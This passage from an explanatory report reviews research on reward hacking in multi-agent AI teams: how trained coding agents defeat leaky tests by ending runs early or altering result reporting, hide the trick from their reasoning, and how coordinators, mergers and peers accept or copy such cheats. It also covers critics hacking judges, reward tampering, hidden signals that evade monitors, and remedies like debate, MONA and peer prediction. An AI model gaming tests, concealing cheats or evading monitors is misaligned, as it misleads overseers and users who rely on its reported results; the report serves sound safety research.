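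It isn't obvious why counterfactual credit would help, since it uses the same easily fooled grader. Park suggests that it ties each agent's reward to its real effect, but that effect is measured by the grader's score, which persuasive writing can also raise. The method may simply have put less pressure on the grader, whose scores ended lower than with the other two team rewards. The project's "collusion probe", a simple text classifier, used only the chat to identify the episodes with the largest difference between score and truth, with an accuracy of 67% to 74%. But it did just as well for the single agent, which had nobody to collude with, so its accuracy doesn't establish collusion.

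## How does a wrongly accepted result spread through a team?

Suppose the coordinator accepts the cost worker's invented price. The mistake can spread beyond that draft in three ways. The coordinator may give the same worker more of the next job, the invented price may remain after the drafts are merged, and other workers may read the accepted draft and start inventing prices themselves.

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured these effects on programming tasks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, by Yuepeng Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke University, covers all three routes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines copying in more detail. In nearly all of these experiments, an automatic test rather than a coordinator determines which work passes, and neither study trains the agents that adopt the cheat.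 The results apply most directly to systems that select and reuse work while their models stay fixed.

### Training a worker to cheat

Hu and colleagues wanted workers that cheat out of habit, without being told to. They first trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, each on about 47,000 invented documents. The documents described how coding tests work and how a program can defeat them, and called such shortcuts misaligned. They then gave the models ordinary instruction training, with any mention of the tricks filtered out of the data. Finally, they trained each model with GRPO for 500 steps on 1,461 hard competition problems.

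Most of the reward in that last stage came from a leaky test. It loads every file the model submits, so a submission can interfere with the test. One cheat ends the test run before it can record a failure, and another changes how the results are reported. The researchers used a separate strict test only for measurement. It runs the solution separately and compares its answers with the expected ones. A submission counts as a cheat if it contains a known trick, passes the leaky test and fails the strict one. Hu and colleagues checked 400 of these by hand, and all were cheats.

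All four models learned to cheat, and two served as the cheating workers in the later experiments. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly altered the reporting, and Gemma 3 12B mostly ended the test early. A coordinator that read their reasoning would often have missed the trick, because Gemma's reasoning left it out in every case examined and Qwen's hid or disguised it in about 30%. In a separate version, the researchers described the tricks in the models' instructions and sometimes forbade them. This delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

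### More work for the worker that cheats

In the routing experiment, a coordinator assigned each task to one of four workers. One was a cheating worker, and the others ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. For each worker, the coordinator saw a neutral name, a made-up size and cost, the worker's earlier submissions, and how often those submissions had passed the leaky test. Its instructions were to get as many tasks as possible solved correctly at a low cost.

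Hu and colleagues ran a matched control to test whether coordinators chose the cheating worker only because it was cheap, since its listed cost was 2 and two of the others cost 4 and 8. In the control, an honest version of the same model took the cheating worker's place under the same name, size and cost. Several coordinators chose the cheating worker more often than its honest counterpart. Several also did so when the researchers removed the sizes and costs, so the pass record is the most likely reason. The coordinators could have read the submissions and found the trick, but the good record evidently outweighed whatever they noticed. The workers had neutral names, which also rules out the preference for familiar family labels discussed earlier.

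In a made-up example, three honest workers each solve 60% of their tasks, and the test passes exactly those. A fourth worker cheats and passes the test on 95% of its tasks but solves only 10%.

| Share of tasks sent to the cheating worker | Work that passes | Work that is right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 69% | 48% |
| 70% | 85% | 25% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would conclude that the coordinator had become better at delegating.

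### Does the cheat survive merging?

Merging gives the team another chance to discard bad work. Hu and colleagues had a cheating worker and three honest ones solve the same problem independently. Another model then wrote the team's final answer after reading all four solutions and their results on the leaky test, but not the workers' names. The table shows how often the final answer was a cheat on problems where the cheating worker's solution had passed. The last column gives the higher of the rates for the two kinds of cheat.

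| Model that merges | Altered reporting, no honest solution passes | Early exit, no honest solution passes | An honest solution also passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1% | 42.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1% | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

None of the fourteen models tested delivered a cheat more than 1% of the time when an honest solution also passed. Cheats got through mainly on problems that the honest workers had failed, and GRPO reinforces an accepted cheat most strongly on those problems.

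The high rates are based on little data. The published percentages are consistent with about 13 problems for the altered reporting and 32 for the early exit, each merged three times. The instructions also called for a final solution and didn't include the option of reporting failure. A coordinator that could tell the council "no worker found a reliable price" might let fewer invented prices through.

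### Which models copy a cheat?

Hu and colleagues measured copying by showing a coding agent several submissions that a cheating worker had written for other tasks. They told the agent that these were team solutions that had passed the grader, then gave it a new problem to solve. In a second version, an agent whose first attempt failed the leaky test received the error messages and could revise its code.

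The table gives results with ten examples. The rates in the last column, unlike the others, are based only on runs in which the first attempt failed.

| Model | First attempt, altered reporting | First attempt, early exit | Revisions after a failure, altered reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
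| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 1.4% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Agents copied the altered reporting more than the early exit, probably because it looks like ordinary test configuration that a programmer might reuse.

GPT-5.5 almost never copied on its first attempt. It was probably able to, since it is a strong coding model and adopted the cheat in about a quarter of the runs where its first attempt failed. Its low first-attempt rate therefore doesn't show that it would resist under pressure. Testing only first attempts would also have made Claude Sonnet 4.6 look safer than it was.

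Weaker models may rarely copy a cheat because they can't recognise or reproduce it. Llama 3.3 70B almost never copied the cheat from code. But when the cheating Qwen worker acted as a planner and described the approach in words, Llama cheated on 16% of problems with a single attempt, and on 41% when it could retry and the planner could revise the plan. With an honest planner, it never cheated. A coordinator that has learned a cheat could pass it to its workers through its instructions in the same way.

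Agents also copied cheating through a shared memory. A cheating worker and a second agent solved the same tasks side by side for twelve rounds, and the memory stored every submission with its result. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the altered reporting in 28.7% of its submissions and Qwen3-235B in 16.0%, while GPT-5.5 never copied it. These rates are lower than with ten cheating examples, perhaps because the memory also held the agent's own work.

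### When does a cheat grow, and when does it fade?

A cheat that one agent copies may still die out if later agents see mostly honest work. Hu and colleagues derive a condition for this. Agents work in a chain, and each sees $k$ accepted submissions from the agent before it. Let $x$ be the share of cheats among those submissions. When $x$ is small, the chance that an agent sees a cheat is about $kx$, and it then copies the cheat successfully with probability $\theta$. About $k\theta x$ of its attempts therefore become accepted cheats, while a share $u$ pass without cheating. The share of cheats among the work it passes on is roughly

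$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x = Rx.$$

The cheat's share of accepted work grows if $R$ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five examples and has a 10% chance of copying the cheat when one of them contains it. If agents solve 40% of their tasks honestly, $R$ is 5 × 0.1 / 0.4, or 1.25, and a cheat that starts at 1% of accepted work reaches about 3% after five steps. If they solve 80% honestly, $R$ is 0.625 and the cheat falls to about 0.1%. The chance of copying is the same in both cases, but the cheat's share shrinks in the second because more honest work is accepted.

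The formula assumes that agents see a random sample of accepted work, never cheat without an example, and respond the same way at every step. It also applies only while a cheat is rare. If seeing several cheats is much more persuasive than seeing one, a cheat that is already common could keep spreading even with $R$ below 1.

Hu and colleagues tested the formula with chains of six agents. Only the first agent in each chain saw work from the original cheating worker. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheat. On hard tasks, it persisted in several chains, and the early-exit cheat grew in chains built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

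In the chains that grew, the assumption that agents respond the same way at every step was wrong. As agents copied the early exit, they added comments that presented it as reasonable, which became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain. For Gemini on hard tasks, the researchers estimated $R$ at 3.40 (95% interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the copied code contained such comments and below 1 when it didn't. Agents were also more likely to copy code from the end of the chain than the original. With ten examples, Qwen3-235B copied the original early exit 15.6% of the time and the evolved version 87.1%.

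In a second test, Hu and colleagues mixed correct solutions into what each agent could draw on. They calculated that the cheat should stop growing when these made up about 53% of candidate submissions. The cheat grew when no correct solutions were mixed in, persisted at 36%, and faded at 53% and 69%. They ran each condition only three times, but the result supports the idea that a team can suppress a cheat by accepting more correct work as well as by copying less.

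Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive a similar threshold for ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong fact that one agent repeats from another. In their model, a mistake spreads at first if

$$\beta\rho > \delta,$$

where $\beta$ is the chance of adopting it from one neighbour in a round, $\delta$ is the chance of dropping it, and $\rho$ measures how densely the agents read each other's output. If a coordinator exchanges messages with $n$ workers that don't read each other's, $\rho$ is $\sqrt{n}$, or about 1.7 for the three bus workers. In teams organised around a central agent, the best-fitting values were 0.67 for $\beta$ and zero for $\delta$. The agents essentially never dropped the planted mistake, and in the end all of them adopted it. This model has no equivalent of $u$, because a wrong fact doesn't compete with correct submissions for a place among the examples.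 An invented price in the coordinator's own notes may behave more like Xie and colleagues' mistakes, while a habit of inventing prices may behave more like a coding cheat.

### Reviewing work before others see it

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of review, both in teams where the cheating Qwen worker wrote the plans. In self-review, each coding agent had to check before submitting whether its code solved the problem or merely passed the test, and rewrite it if necessary. Every model tested cheated less, but most still cheated sometimes.

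A separate verifier, which read the code and accepted or rejected it, blocked most cheats. But most verifiers accepted more cheats when the researchers told them that all automated tests had passed. This should have made very little difference, because the verifier's job was to catch code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found the same weakness in judges of code more generally. Their verdicts moved towards whichever answer the prompt favoured, even when the code was unchanged, so they became more accurate when that answer was right and much less accurate when it was wrong.

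In another version, the verifier returned its objections and the team tried again. Every verifier reduced the share of problems on which the team delivered a cheat, and several cut it to zero or nearly zero. But even the strictest verifiers rejected some genuine solutions.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six models reviewed short programs, some of them faulty. They wrongly rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 16.0% when they also had to explain and propose a fix. They accepted only about 1% of the faulty ones. Many of the supposedly correct programs turned out to have real defects, and removing those lowered the wrongful rejection rates to 3.7% and 5.9%. Showing the reviewers how the program performed on a few examples slightly reduced both kinds of error. Test results therefore don't generally mislead reviewers unless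 the program under review has tampered with the test, which the faulty programs in this study did not do.

Rejecting good work can also weaken the protection against spread. If a verifier accepts a share $a_H$ of cheats and a share $a_N$ of other passing work, the spread factor becomes

$$R_{\text{gate}} = R\,\frac{a_H}{a_N}.$$

When $R$ is 3.40, a verifier that accepts 10% of cheats and 90% of honest work lowers the factor to 0.38. If it accepts only 30% of honest work, the factor is 1.13 and the cheat grows, even though the verifier still catches the same share of cheats. The formula assumes that acceptance doesn't make a cheat more tempting to copy, but Vaid's experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

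### Does a rejected cheat stop spreading?

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent worked on a programming problem whose visible tests included one wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

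In the first round, 33% of agents in teams cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone, although the record did not yet contain anything to copy. Vaid found that the increase came from an extra sentence that only the teams had received, which explained that any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it.

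Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of copying. The first agents cheated spontaneously, so some problems may have prompted both them and later agents to cheat. Vaid's later experiments avoid this by deliberately placing cheats in the record.

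| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat had a large effect on all three, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never copied on its first attempt, while an earlier Claude model was among those that copied most. Neither study therefore supports a general ranking of developers. The tasks also differ, since Vaid's instructions forbade the cheat and offered an honest alternative, while the agents in Hu and colleagues' copying experiment received no such rule.

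Labels affected how often agents copied a cheat, but rejection was a weak defence. Most GPT-5.6 Luna agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected in the record. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In the experiment closest to a coordinator that grades work, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

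It is unclear how much of that 34% comes from seeing the cheat, because the experiment had no group that saw an empty record under the same reviewer. In Vaid's other experiments, between 0% and 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated without seeing any example, depending partly on whether the instructions included the sentence about acceptance. The result does show that many agents can still cheat when the reviewer is accurate.

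Vaid considers two explanations for copying: an accepted cheat may look like permission, or it may show agents a method that works. The effect of the labels supports the first, as does the cheating that followed the bare statement of the grading rule. In support of the second, showing single agents a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted did not raise it further. If a coordinator rejects a bad draft but leaves it in the shared files, it removes the apparent permission, but agents can still see the method. Whether deleting the draft would work better is untested.

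### Warnings, new tasks and large networks

Honest agents can slow the spread if they warn their teammates before the record labels the cheat accepted. When agents could see an unlabelled cheat, 20% cheated after a teammate posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. When the record had already labelled the cheat accepted, 82% cheated after the same warning. The warning's placement also mattered, since an honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, only reduced the number of agents copying the cheat from 81 of 84 to 78 of 84. *Mind Viruses* (2026), which studied ideas that agents spread by openly persuading one another, found that the ideas did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them. Vaid's results suggest that such warnings work less well against something the system has approved.

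The effect also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next one in the same conversation, even though the record contained nothing to copy, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. In the peer-verification game described earlier, however, private notes appeared to be an important step towards collusion. What notes pass on may therefore depend on whether they record a rule or only the state of the work.

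To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after the same number of rounds.

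On the other problem Vaid used, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The spread therefore depends heavily on the task, and two problems are too few to show why. Agents can also start cheating without seeing a teammate cheat. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail honestly, compared with none of those with an empty record. Some agents in the networks may have cheated because they saw that honest work didn't pass.

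### What planted cheats and a faulty test leave uncertain

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the first cheat. The experiments measure what happens after a cheat appears, not how often one appears, and a team's total risk depends on both. Hu and colleagues' cheating workers came from unusual training, and versions trained without the documents or without the reinforcement learning caused almost no copying. Vaid's first-round result shows that cheats can arise without being planted, but on tasks that agents could not pass honestly.

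Who wrote a planted cheat also affects how often agents copy it. In one of Vaid's experiments, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Researchers who write their own examples could therefore underestimate how often agents copy cheats.

The faulty test probably has the opposite effect. In Vaid's tasks no correct solution can pass, so the honest success rate $u$ is zero, the spread factor has no upper limit, and every accepted entry in the record is a cheat. If a coordinator accepted 90% of good drafts, the record would also contain honest work that could crowd out the cheats. When Vaid added a note saying that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so confusion about the test explains some but not all of the cheating.

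Cheating on code tests is also easier to recognise than cheating on most of the work coordinators grade. Hu and colleagues counted three known tricks, but invented bus prices would be harder to count. There is some evidence that other agents' behaviour matters outside programming. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as purchasing assistants under a rule that large orders must go to certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Telling the models what had happened to a peer, such as that it had escaped an audit, led to large failures to follow the rule. However, the models did not see the peer's work, and none of them coordinated or graded anyone.

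The break-in at Hugging Face is a naturally occurring case. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that some of the OpenAI agents justified continuing the attack by pointing out that their peers were doing it, and that agents used exploits others had shared. But an agent was unlikely to find the hidden message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents that followed their peers may have been the ones most likely to cheat anyway.

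## Can training be designed so that honest work earns the better grade?

If honest work reliably earned better grades than cheating, training would not reinforce cheating, and teammates would have little reason to copy it. Researchers have tried adding an opponent that argues against the work, grading the work before its consequences are known, tying the grade to facts a program can check, and comparing independent reports. Another method leaves the incentives alone but makes a learned cheat easier to read. None of the experiments trained workers on grades from a coordinator that also used their work. The closest is a version of one approval experiment in which a second model acted on what the first had written.

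### Debate

When Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on a weaker judge's grades, the model learned to impersonate the judge. They proposed debate as a remedy. A solver, "Alice", answers a mathematics problem, and a critic, "Bob", reads the solution and argues against it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is $r$, the share of votes for her, and Bob's is $1-r$, so if Alice gets six of the eight votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

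One model plays both Alice and Bob under different instructions, and training updates it on both roles while the judge's parameters stay fixed. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's purpose is to make the reward more accurate. In the bus example, a critic would earn its reward by opening the tender document and pointing out that the price isn't there.

| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
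|---|---|
| Judge's grade of the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the first and last rows, about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent. They ran the single-policy baseline three times, debate four times with slightly different settings, and training on known answers once.

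After peaking, the baseline's accuracy fell as training continued, while debate's stayed close to its best. In practice, this stability matters more than two extra points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

The critic also hacked the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that accuracy collapsed. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, although at 150 words Bob still used bold text and emphatic language. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless something restrains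 the players.

Telling the critic, Bob, to be honest and confirm correct solutions didn't work. Bob was rewarded for winning, so it nitpicked as much as a critic told to attack. When the judge was weakened, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply to Bob before the weakened judge brought accuracy almost back to the level of an ordinary debate with the stronger judge, but replying didn't help when the judge was already strong.

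Two of their less successful experiments are relevant to coordinators. Hacking developed faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it graded one at a time, so coordinators that pick among drafts may have the same problem. Debate against a critic that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than the baseline, so adding an off-the-shelf reviewer may not be enough if the workers keep learning.

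Kenton and colleagues describe similar but less encouraging experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which debate made the solver more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest the results differed because the problems in that study were easier, so the starting model had little left to learn. The two studies also used different models and training methods, so the cause is uncertain.

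The debaters' rewards always add up to 1, so no agreement can raise both, and Tirole's condition for preventing side deals holds automatically. But debaters could still collude for reasons other than reward. Kenton and colleagues say in their post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that models that were already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to do this. They did find that training overcame instructions telling Alice to give wrong answers, but an instruction is probably easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in earlier training.

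### Approval before the consequences

Some cheats take more than one step. Suppose the cost worker proposes the checks that the coordinator will run on the worker's draft, and then writes the draft. The numbers below are made up.

| Checks the worker proposes | Grade for the checks | Grade for the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

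Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the rewards that follow it, so the worker learns to propose trivial checks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that connection. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step $a$ in situation $s$ only on

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. In the table, both sets of checks earn 0.9, so training no longer favours the trivial ones. It doesn't favour the thorough ones either, unless the overseer values thoroughness.

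In one experiment that closely followed this pattern, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, such as ones that all had the same answer. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve, which may have affected what it learned.

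In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model signalled nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model can without using nationality, so MONA had prevented the hidden signal.

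MONA doesn't prevent cheats that take a single step. Inventing a price and citing a real document is one step if the worker does both in the same draft. MONA also reduces performance, because the agent can't learn a good plan whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose move 37 experts at first took for a mistake. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, whose errors they considered easy enough to detect and fix.

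Decoupled approval deals with another problem, actions that interfere with the grade itself. A worker might edit the coordinator's grading notes so that every draft gets extra points. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose the method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The policy independently picks two actions. The agent carries out one and receives a grade for the other, and training uses only that grade.

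Let $k$ be the graded action, $\delta(k)$ its honest grade and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. Training moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(k)$, which makes $k$ more likely, by an amount proportional to the grade. On average, the change is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)].$$

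The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. The extra points go to whichever action the policy submits for grading, so over many rounds they don't reinforce tampering or any other action.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and can move the blocks whose positions store its feedback. The methods in the two approval rows below use policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO.

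| Training | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Optimising approval one step at a time produced most of the improvement, and decoupling reduced the remaining tampering by two thirds. With Q-learning, a different learning method, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The agent with a secure reward had no reason to tamper, so its 6% tampering rate was probably accidental. The detector had caught a separately trained agent in 98% of episodes, but an agent trained against the detector learned to evade it.

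Decoupled approval earned about 7% less true reward than the secure setup. The gap could be larger in practice, because the approval in this experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards. A language model judging bus prices would be much less accurate, and decoupling doesn't correct the error if the model accepts an invented price as real.

For the extra points to cancel out, tampering must also raise all grades equally. Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises grades specifically for actions like itself. If a worker persuades the coordinator to trust any citation, this raises the grades of invented prices in particular, so the extra points don't cancel out.

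### Tying the judge to something checkable

Another approach bases part of the judge's verdict on a check that a program can run. The 2025 system CriticLean, by Peng, Yao and colleagues, does this when translating mathematics problems into Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The Lean compiler rejects translations that aren't valid code. A critic model then judges whether a valid translation still states the original problem. If a translation fails either check, the system tries again.

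The compiler and the critic catch different mistakes. If the original problem concerns every even number greater than 2 and the translation leaves out "greater than 2", the code may still compile but state a different problem, which only the critic can catch. The critic learns from translations already labelled right or wrong, so it doesn't score well in training by approving everything. A policy trained on the critic's verdicts could still exploit the critic's mistakes about meaning, but it couldn't get invalid code past the compiler.

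PROVE applies the same principle when it rewards insisting on the complete log. By contrast, having a judge reason before grading may improve its judgment, but the grade still depends entirely on that judgment.

A check is only useful if the worker can't control it and it tests the right thing. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment, a program ran the tests correctly, but the model being graded had written them. Checking that a bus price appears in the cited document would catch the invented price, but not the price of the wrong bus.

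Developers who have some known answers must also decide where to use them. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to reward the critic during training. It learned to classify solutions to new problems reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that known answers may be more useful for training the judge than for training a critic to persuade it. A small number may be enough, since known answers for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*.

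### Peer prediction

If nobody can check an agent's report, developers can still compare it with another agent's. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which rewards an agent for how well its report predicts another agent's. Two agents who look at the same thing honestly will tend to see the same thing, so an honest report should be a good predictor.

Suppose two workers separately check whether a tender document supports a price. Eighty per cent of prices are sound, and each check is right 90% of the time. A worker that finds a price sound should expect the other to report "sound" 88% of the time. If it finds the price unsound, that expectation falls to 35%. The payment rule converts the worker's report into the matching forecast $q$ and pays

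$$1-(x-q)^2,$$

where $x$ is 1 if the other worker reports "sound" and 0 otherwise. The table shows the first worker's average pay.

| First worker | Other worker is honest | Other worker always says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Always says "sound" | 0.79 | 0.99 |

A worker earns a higher grade by being honest if the other worker is honest. But if the other always says "sound", saying the same earns a higher grade than honesty. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning neither worker gains by changing alone. Workers who both always say "sound" earn higher grades than workers who are both honest, and they don't need to open any documents.

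A standard fix, from Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), is to subtract the agreement expected on unrelated items from the agreement on the same item. Honest workers' reports match 82% of the time on the same price and 62% of the time on two different prices, so the workers earn 0.20. Workers that always say "sound" agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing.

The repair doesn't stop workers from agreeing on a shortcut. Suppose both report whether the draft contains a citation, without checking what the cited document says, and 74% of drafts contain one. Their reports always match on the same draft and match 62% of the time on different drafts, so they earn 0.38, almost twice the honest reward. This makes peer prediction risky for workers built on the same model, which are likely to detect the same superficial features.

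Early tests on language models are encouraging. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, rewarded several judge models for informative agreement with one another. This improved factual accuracy without known answers or changes to the models' parameters. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier fine-tuning had made deceptive. Training restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when a model with only 0.135 billion parameters calculated the reward. As the gap in ability between the judge and the judged model grew, peer prediction became more resistant to deception, whereas ordinary model judges became less reliable. These results don't rule out shared shortcuts, which might appear only when the workers train together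 for longer.

### Optimising instructions instead of weights

Developers can also leave the reward as it is and optimize the model's written instructions instead of its parameters. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) does this with a Qwen3 model. The model attempts some tasks, and a stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards and rewrites the instructions. If the new version leads to a higher reward, it joins a pool of candidates for further rewriting. Any cheat this process finds is likely to appear in the instructions in plain English.

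One of their tasks resembles a worker's decision about whether to include caveats. The model links two words through a chain of common phrases, then lists reasons why each link might be invalid. The judge reads this self-criticism before scoring the links, so admitting doubts can lower the reward. A cheating model therefore stops providing the self-criticism that the user asked for.

The table compares prompts and models that cheated often on this task. It shows in what share of the cheating cases a monitor found the cheat stated in the text.

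| How the model learned | Text the monitor read | Cheat stated |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The model's reasoning | 1% |
| Optimised instructions | The instructions | 32% |
| Optimised instructions, with the optimiser told to look for cheats | The instructions | 93% |

The 32% comes from a single run, because the optimiser seldom found this cheat without encouragement. Another task rewards agreeing with the delusions of users who trust AI, but not with those of sceptical users. On that task, the size of the advantage depends on which model does the monitoring. GPT-5 found the cheat in 45% of the reasoning samples from the models that cheated most, while Biddulph and Carroll estimate that Claude Opus 5 would have found it in about 75%. The two monitors disagreed on 18% of the reasoning samples but only 4% of the instructions, because instructions usually state the cheat outright.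 One prompt, which Biddulph reproduces in an earlier post, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, sorts users into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer" and tells the model to validate the believer's suspicions.

Developers can then have a model delete the cheat from the instructions. On the word-chain task, this cut the cheating rate from 47% to 25% and raised the true reward from 0.39 to 0.49. It worked because the editing model had been told which cheat to remove. When the model was given only a general definition of reward hacking, the cheating rate fell only to 43%. It didn't identify "Do NOT include critique" as a cheat, possibly because it couldn't see that users had asked for critique.

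This readability has limits. Biddulph and Carroll chose cheats that don't require written reasoning, and more complicated ones might be just as visible in a trained model's reasoning. The instructions may also omit anything the model already does, so a worker that invents prices before optimisation could go on doing so under instructions that look harmless. On two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the performance of reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning required 20 to 160 times as many attempts.

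### What changes when the judge needs the output?

A coordinator may gain by accepting a draft, because it can then stop working on the draft. Zhang found no published method that explicitly trains the stopping decision with reinforcement learning, so claims about how these designs work under a coordinator are mostly inference.

The most direct evidence comes from a variation on the loan experiment, in which Farquhar and colleagues graded the rewritten application by the result of using it instead of by the judge's opinion. A frozen model read the text and made the loan decision, and the writing model was graded on the quality of that decision. The writing model still trained on only one step, but it again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to the tone and its decisions then scored higher. MONA therefore no longer protects against this if the coordinator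 grades a draft by how well the finished report does.

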